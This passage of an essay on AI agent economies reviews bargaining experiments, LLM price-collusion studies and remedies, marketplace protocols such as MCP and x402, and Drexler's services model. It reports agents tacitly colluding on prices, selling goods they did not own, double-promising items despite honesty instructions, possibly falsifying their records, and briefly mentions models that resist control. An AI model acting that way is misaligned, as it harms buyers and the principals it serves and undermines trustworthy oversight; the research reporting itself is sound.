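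Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

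The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who used each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the trial provides little evidence about how agents behave when someone is trying to cheat them.

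### Taking the first offer

The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had the opposite fault from the GPT-5.4 traders. The Microsoft-led simulation had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for the restaurant or building contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. When given a list of the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

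The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still when the search returned more of them. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not do better as a result.

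Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third hardly ever. This gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sellers in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their service. Buyers in the Information Bazaar were also sensitive to the order of offers. A marketplace could reduce this bias by collecting offers for a fixed time and presenting them together.

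These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers better. But in the double auction, a newer model failed in a different way, so skill in one kind of market is weak evidence of skill in another.

Anthropic notes that its findings on how a model's size affects its bargaining resemble those of an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). That study also found that some agents exceeded their buyers' budgets or sold below their sellers' costs. If a stronger model gets a better price, the other side gets a worse one, so giving everyone an agent does not make the market fair.

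### How prices can rise without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. They don't need to exchange messages. Suppose two providers sell similar forecasts that cost $1 each to produce. The table gives their profits per round, calculated with the demand formula from the main pricing experiments.

| Prices | First provider's profit | Second provider's profit |
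|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, the price at which neither provider can gain by changing only its own price. It is above cost because the forecasts differ, so a provider that charges slightly more keeps some customers. A monopolist that owned both providers would charge $1.93.

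If both start at $1.93, the first provider can gain about $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if the second responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the first loses about $11 in every later round. The cut is not worth making if

value of a dollar next round ≥ (41.2 − 33.8) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39 dollars now

Any reasonably patient seller that expects retaliation will therefore leave its price alone.

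Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models collude when setting prices. Two GPT-4 agents, each instructed to maximise long-run profit, set prices for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. One prompt also included an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, and total profits came close to a monopolist's with the first.

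The agents' written plans suggest why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next step, the agent set a higher price. They report that their main findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

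High prices alone are weaker evidence of collusion than the replaced plans, which show that concern about retaliation itself raises prices. Struski and colleagues point out that language models may fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding, as in the double auction. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) found that misleading market information can also distort the prices an agent sets.

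### What brought prices down

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. The table shows the results for the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Runs above the competitive price | Collusion index |
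|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | 0.57 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | 0.24 |
| Damages for overcharging, deducted from profits | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | −0.37 |

The damages worked even though the agents did not know the formula and saw only that high prices earned them less. However, the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices. A real regulator would have to estimate them from cost and demand data, which the sellers might prefer to hide. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but any extra competitor lowers prices somewhat, with or without collusion. Garra allows for this by using a lower competitive price of $1.38 in that row.

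Changing the prompt lowered prices more than the warning or the damages did. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was $1.40 without any remedy, slightly below the competitive level. But sellers choose their own prompts, and they have no reason to choose one that lowers their profits. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment used one model and only seven runs per condition.

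*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between sellers can also undermine high prices. In one experiment, a patient agent competed with one that cared only about immediate profit. The impatient agent had no reason to fear retaliation in later rounds, so it planned to undercut its rival.

### Drexler's principles against collusion

Drexler's advice on collusion mainly concerns AI systems that might work together to deceive their users, but much of it also applies to collusion on prices. He recommends using many systems with different knowledge and roles, limiting their memory and their communication with one another, and assigning some to find fault with the others.

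The pricing experiments support some of this advice. Adding a seller helped, as did a difference in patience. Using different software is less reliable, because Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two firms used different pricing agents. Blocking messages did not prevent collusion either, since the agents could respond to each other's prices. Hiding past prices from sellers might help, but buyers need to see prices to compare offers, and a seller could pose as a buyer. Critics also have a difficult job, because there may be no secret agreement to find.

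### Sandboxed agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) propose treating agents that trade with one another as a "sandbox economy". They ask how easily money and problems should be able to pass between this economy and the human one. Without deliberate design, they expect the two to become closely connected, so that failures could spread. They suggest, among other things, holding auctions in which everyone's agent starts with the same budget.

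Separating an agent market from the real economy limits the damage from dishonest trading. The false sales in *BazaarBench*, for example, cost nobody real money. But a market for data cannot be completely separated, because someone running a weather station needs real money to buy instruments.

Everyone in *Project Deal* started with $100, but the people with Opus agents still got better terms, so equal budgets would not be enough to make trading fair. An auction, particularly a second-price one, would leave less room for haggling, but GPT-5.4 wasted many of the possible gains in a double auction, one of the most common market designs in finance. Sandboxes may therefore be most useful for testing particular agents under particular rules before their principals trust them with real money.

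### Identity, reputation and liability

Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets for agents need legal foundations that people take for granted, starting with identity. A buyer cannot sue or avoid a seller it cannot identify. Some of the technology is now appearing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, as the protocol for checking an agent's identity and past behaviour, and x402 as the protocol for payments.

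Hadfield and Koh's first option for liability is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. In one *BazaarBench* run, an agent accepted $150 for a vacuum cleaner it did not own. If victims could trace the seller and recover their money in one case out of four, the penalty on top of the refund would have to exceed $450 to make the fraud unprofitable, because 0.75 × $150 = 0.25 × $450. Such a penalty could deter principals from giving dishonest instructions, which more than doubled the share of bad deals in that experiment.

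Liability is harder to apply when an agent disobeys. Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people responsible for actions they could not foresee or prevent. All five models promised items twice despite instructions to trade honestly. But now that tests have documented such failures, principals may find it harder to call them unforeseeable. The second option is to make the agent itself a legal person, like a company. It would then need its own assets, which a court could seize to compensate victims.

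Reputation did not prevent cheating in *BazaarBench*. Agents could rate and report one another, but new failures still occurred in the last ten days of all three 30-day markets. Ratings may be even worse at exposing a lack of skill, since the employees in *Project Deal* did not notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. Records kept by the marketplace, such as comparisons of an agent's prices with others for the same item, would be more informative. But Hadfield and Koh warn that long records can steer trade towards a few established agents, and that agents may learn to erase or falsify them.

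They also suggest that governments might license agents for certain markets after testing them. The choice of model could matter a great deal. When agents in *BazaarBench* were told to exploit others, the share of bad deals ranged from 16.2% for GPT-5.5 to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI makes both models, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how an agent will trade.

A licensing authority would also have to check that a trader was still running the approved model, which is difficult because some resellers of inference already substitute cheaper ones. It would need to test each model under both ordinary and dishonest instructions, because ordinary tests alone would have led it to approve GPT-5.4 as readily as GPT-5.5.

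## Will AI services be bought on open markets or from a few integrated firms?

Trading with strangers takes identity checks, ratings and sometimes lawsuits. A company that owns both its agents and the services they use can avoid most of this by directing its own systems. This is Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, which Miller and Drexler applied to small programs and which also applies to whole AI companies. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) states his rule that a firm stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it on the market. AI agents could lower both costs, so firms could grow or shrink.

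### Cheaper markets and cheaper management

Buyers who use a market have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that suppliers comply. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do this work at very low cost. For example, an agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, or start negotiating for a summer rental 18 months ahead. They therefore expect firms to change what they make themselves and what they buy.

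*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the argument to AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Customers used to buy complete packages because sellers charged less to connect parts from different suppliers, handle errors and match data formats than customers would have spent doing it themselves. If an agent can connect the parts cheaply, customers will pay a seller only for the parts that remain hard to assemble.

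Suppose a furniture company wants AI to check its supplier contracts. It could hire separate firms to read the documents, search case law and draft changes, or buy the whole job from one firm that manages these steps internally. The figures for this company are invented. Each sum in the table is the cost of the work on one contract plus the cost of coordinating it.

| | Separate suppliers | One integrated firm |
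|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | $20 + $30 = $50 | $28 + $12 = $40 |
| Agents cut coordination costs between firms by 80% | $20 + $6 = $26 | $28 + $12 = $40 |
| Agents also cut coordination costs inside the firm by 80% | $20 + $6 = $26 | $28 + $2.40 = $30.40 |

The middle row is the case Shahidi and colleagues consider. The bottom row adds an argument from *An Economy of AI Agents*, which attributes the limits on a firm's size to human nature. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather work less, so managers have to supervise them. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle train them not to shirk.

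Once coordination is cheap everywhere, the choice depends mainly on who can do the work itself most cheaply. The separate suppliers still have the lower total cost in the bottom row, but if the integrated firm could cut the cost of its work from $28 to $18, its total would be $20.40, which is less than theirs.

Large firms may well have an advantage. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, a firm can use the data from its agents' work to improve every copy it runs, and skills from one industry may carry over to another. The paper cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs eventually cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries. Customers would not necessarily suffer, since a large firm does not always have the power to overcharge.

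Some work will probably stay inside firms however cheap the market becomes. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points to tasks that depend on a company's stored records, because moving those records to a new supplier is expensive. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that someone has to be accountable for the result. If a contract check misses a penalty clause, the furniture company must be able to explain how it reached its decision, but the evidence may be spread across three suppliers and the agent that hired them.

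### Open protocols for finding tools and talking to other agents

*Beyond the Sum* lists what agents need in order to trade: identities, payments, a way to find services, and standard interfaces. As of late 2026, open protocols (published rules for exchanging messages) exist for all four.

The most widely used protocol for connecting AI agents to services is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. Connecting 20 AI applications to 500 services could take 10,000 pieces of code. With a common protocol, each application and service needs only one, for a total of 520. The owner of a service runs an MCP server, a small program that lists the available tools and what they do. An agent reads the descriptions and calls the tool it needs.

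Google's Agent2Agent protocol similarly lets an agent publish a description of its skills so that other agents can send it tasks. MCP has since moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces that Claude can delegate long tasks to a server, give it further input while it works, and load instructions the server supplies for complicated jobs.

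No single company controls MCP's development. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 2,500 contributors. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which oversees the protocol, had 305 member organisations by October 2026, including Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada.

The supply of tools is growing fast. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 16,548 servers in a public registry in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 less than six weeks later. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools published by February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so agents in most other industries still had little to connect to. Stein could not observe whether anyone used a tool after downloading it.

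Figures on actual MCP calls come mostly from companies with an interest in the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. It does not give the number of calls in either month, and OpenAI was expanding its support for MCP during that time, so part of the increase reflects a low starting point.

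Much of this traffic probably involves no buying or selling. In the foundation's example, a user asks ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting, and the model checks the user's calendar, email, Slack messages and Google Drive. The user already has accounts with these services, and nobody sets a price for each call. MCP's growth is good evidence that a model and its tools can come from different firms, but much weaker evidence that agents choose among competing sellers.

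An open protocol can also depend heavily on one company. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 addresses of online MCP servers. Cloudflare hosted 85.5% of the servers that responded. The sum of the squares of the hosts' shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.736, where 1 would mean a single host. The servers' owners could move to another host, but until they do, one company's rules and failures affect most of them.

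### How much agents pay one another

The x402 protocol should provide better evidence of trade, because its payments appear on public blockchains. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the protocol's main blockchain, over 280 days to June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, then traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards.

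| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| To a wallet linked to the payer's | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To someone with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In one case, an operator divided $10,000 among 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address sent 98% of what it received back to the operator. Such traffic costs almost nothing to create because the companies that process x402 payments cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees.

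Of the $12.8 million that went to unconnected recipients, only $187,861, or about $670 a day, went to services in the protocol's main public catalogue. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10. Real trade could exceed the catalogue total, since some sellers never list themselves and a payment between linked wallets may reflect a genuine sale elsewhere. Ling and colleagues therefore put the upper limit at $20.3 million.

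Even the totals depend on what researchers count. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) identified only 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, worth $639,049. None of these figures covers ordinary sales of inference, which providers bill to an account or include in a subscription. AI companies sell a lot of inference, but by mid-2026 very little of it was sold on open markets where agents pay one another directly.

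### Personal agents run by single firms

Most people are more likely to get agents as a finished product from one company. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that take on continuing responsibilities. For example, a Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and request a refund once the user approves.

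At first, only subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan could use its Dots agents. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman said this was because of the amount of computing they need. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, saying that its models had become more efficient. Dots can also buy things for Plus users in the United States, with their approval, through a feature called Wallet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats the expansion as a move against Meta's rival agent, Muse. Like Dots, Muse can complete tasks on a user's computer without waiting for a request.

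With Dots, OpenAI supplies the model, the agent and the way to pay. The user sees no price for each model run and cannot take a cheaper bid from another provider. This fits Coase's account of the firm, in which instructions replace market prices in directing work, except that here OpenAI's software gives the instructions.

These agents still have to deal with other companies, over a network that could be open or closed. On an open network, as on the Web, any person's agent could contact any business's agent without a third company's permission. A closed network would be more like a phone's app store, where one company decides who may take part. That company could keep out frauds and settle disputes, but it could also charge for entry and favour its own services.

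Shahidi and colleagues similarly distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for their users on many platforms, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which belong to a platform, like the shoes a bowling alley lends to customers. A bowling-shoe agent has better access to the platform's data and tools. But if one shop sells a lamp for $50 and another sells the same lamp for $45, the first shop has no reason to have its agent mention the lower price, and the customer may never learn of it.

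Platforms can also keep other companies' agents out. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon stopped Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site in September, citing security, privacy and transparency. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that in March a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon.

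Both sides have a reasonable argument. Shahidi and colleagues write that outside agents profit from a platform's data without paying to produce or maintain it, but that a platform that refuses them may be trying to limit competition. (One of the five authors works for Amazon.) Sellers of information could also refuse agents. MCP gives an agent a standard way to connect to a weather station's records, but does not oblige the station's owner to accept the connection. Shahidi told LaMontagne that both outcomes are technically possible, and that companies and regulators are now making choices that will be hard to reverse.

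### Training costs, rivals and switching

A few firms may supply most of the inference even if agents can connect to any provider. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a large fixed cost. Suppose training costs $2 billion and each answer costs 1 cent to compute. A provider that sells 100 billion answers must charge 3 cents each to break even, while one that sells a trillion needs to charge only 1.2 cents. A general model strengthens this advantage of scale, because its provider can spread the training cost over translation, programming and contract checks.

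Some firms avoid the cost of training models by building specialised agents on other companies' models. Shahidi and colleagues give Harvey, Sierra and Decagon as examples. They leave open whether such firms will eventually have to train their own models. If so, Shahidi and colleagues expect the agent market to become about as concentrated as the model market.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, work against concentration. The best of them trail the best closed models but tend to reach the same capabilities later.

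Open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge for tasks that an older model can do. Suppose a contract check is worth 10 cents to the furniture company when the best closed model does it, and 8 cents when an open-weight model does. Many hosts can run the open-weight model, so competition keeps its price near the computing cost of 1 cent. The company gains 7 cents by using it, so it will pay at most 3 cents for the closed model. If the closed provider stopped training, open-weight checks would eventually be worth 10 cents too, and the provider could charge no more than the hosts do. To keep charging more, it has to keep paying for new training runs. If the open-weight model cannot do a task at all, only competition from other closed providers holds the price down.

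Buyers also have to be willing to switch. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and many applications used several models at once. But some new models took customers from rivals, while others mostly attracted new use. This suggests that buyers do not see models as interchangeable, so a provider can keep some power over its prices.

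OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than most. Someone with a personal agent loses more by switching. OpenAI says that Dots learn what matters to their users, and a user who moved to Muse would have to teach a new agent the same things. Open protocols make such a move easier only if users can take the agent's memory with them.

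### Keeping the strongest models off the market

The models on public sale may not be the strongest that exist, because a developer can keep a better one for internal use.

The safety argument for keeping a model internal is that criminals cannot misuse it and rivals cannot train their own models on its answers. But a model that resists control could still do damage from inside the company, and fewer outsiders would be able to test it.

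Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep their best models to themselves. Suppose a developer can earn $10 by selling an hour of computing as inference, but the same hour is worth $15 if the developer uses the model to improve its next one. The developer would do better to keep the model for itself, even if it had no concern about safety. It could still sell what the model produces, such as a finished contract review or a new drug, without selling access. The market in inference would then offer only weaker models, and agents that needed the best analysis would have to buy it as a finished service from one of a few firms.

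### One agent or several

The case for many separate suppliers is stronger if several agents do better work than one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budget. The table shows changes relative to a single agent's score.

| Task | Result with several agents |
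|---|---|
| Financial analysis | About 81% better with a coordinator |
| Browsing the web | About 9% better when agents consulted one another, almost no change with a coordinator |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a crafting game | 39% to 70% worse with every team structure |

In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and a coordinator can combine the results. In the crafting game, each step changes what is possible next, so agents that divide such a task spend much of their budget telling one another what has happened. The furniture company could therefore give 100 unrelated contracts to 100 agents, but it should probably have one agent negotiate each contract from start to finish.

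Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded at a task about 45% of the time. The models they tested are a year old, and current ones pass that level on many more tasks, so the advantage of teams of agents may have shrunk.

Teams of agents can also look better than they are because they use more computing power. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

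In Anthropic's system, all the agents ran on one company's models and the lead agent assigned the work by instruction, so a result in favour of teams there does not show that markets work better. Separate suppliers have a clear advantage only when each has something the others lack, such as private records or a model trained for an unusual task.

### How Drexler's forecast has held up

Drexler expected AI to arrive as many bounded services, and much of what companies sell fits this description. Providers charge for inference by the token. A call to an MCP tool has a stated purpose and ends when the tool returns its result. Harvey, Sierra and Decagon adapt general models to particular kinds of work.

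Drexler also predicted that AI would increasingly develop new services. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers published in January 2025 and 62% of those published in February 2026.

General systems have displaced bounded ones in two ways. First, a few broadly capable models underlie the services and do work that Drexler had expected many specialised systems to do, as he acknowledged in 2023. Second, agents increasingly act through general-purpose tools. Stein sorted tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can book a flight, fill in a tax form or cancel a subscription without a separate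 service for each.

Dots go further by taking on continuing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments or finding customers for a small business. These have no deadline, but Drexler's definition of a service requires one. OpenAI has kept another of his limits by asking users to approve purchases and refund requests. Users therefore make the final decision when money is involved, but the agent has already chosen which offers to show them.
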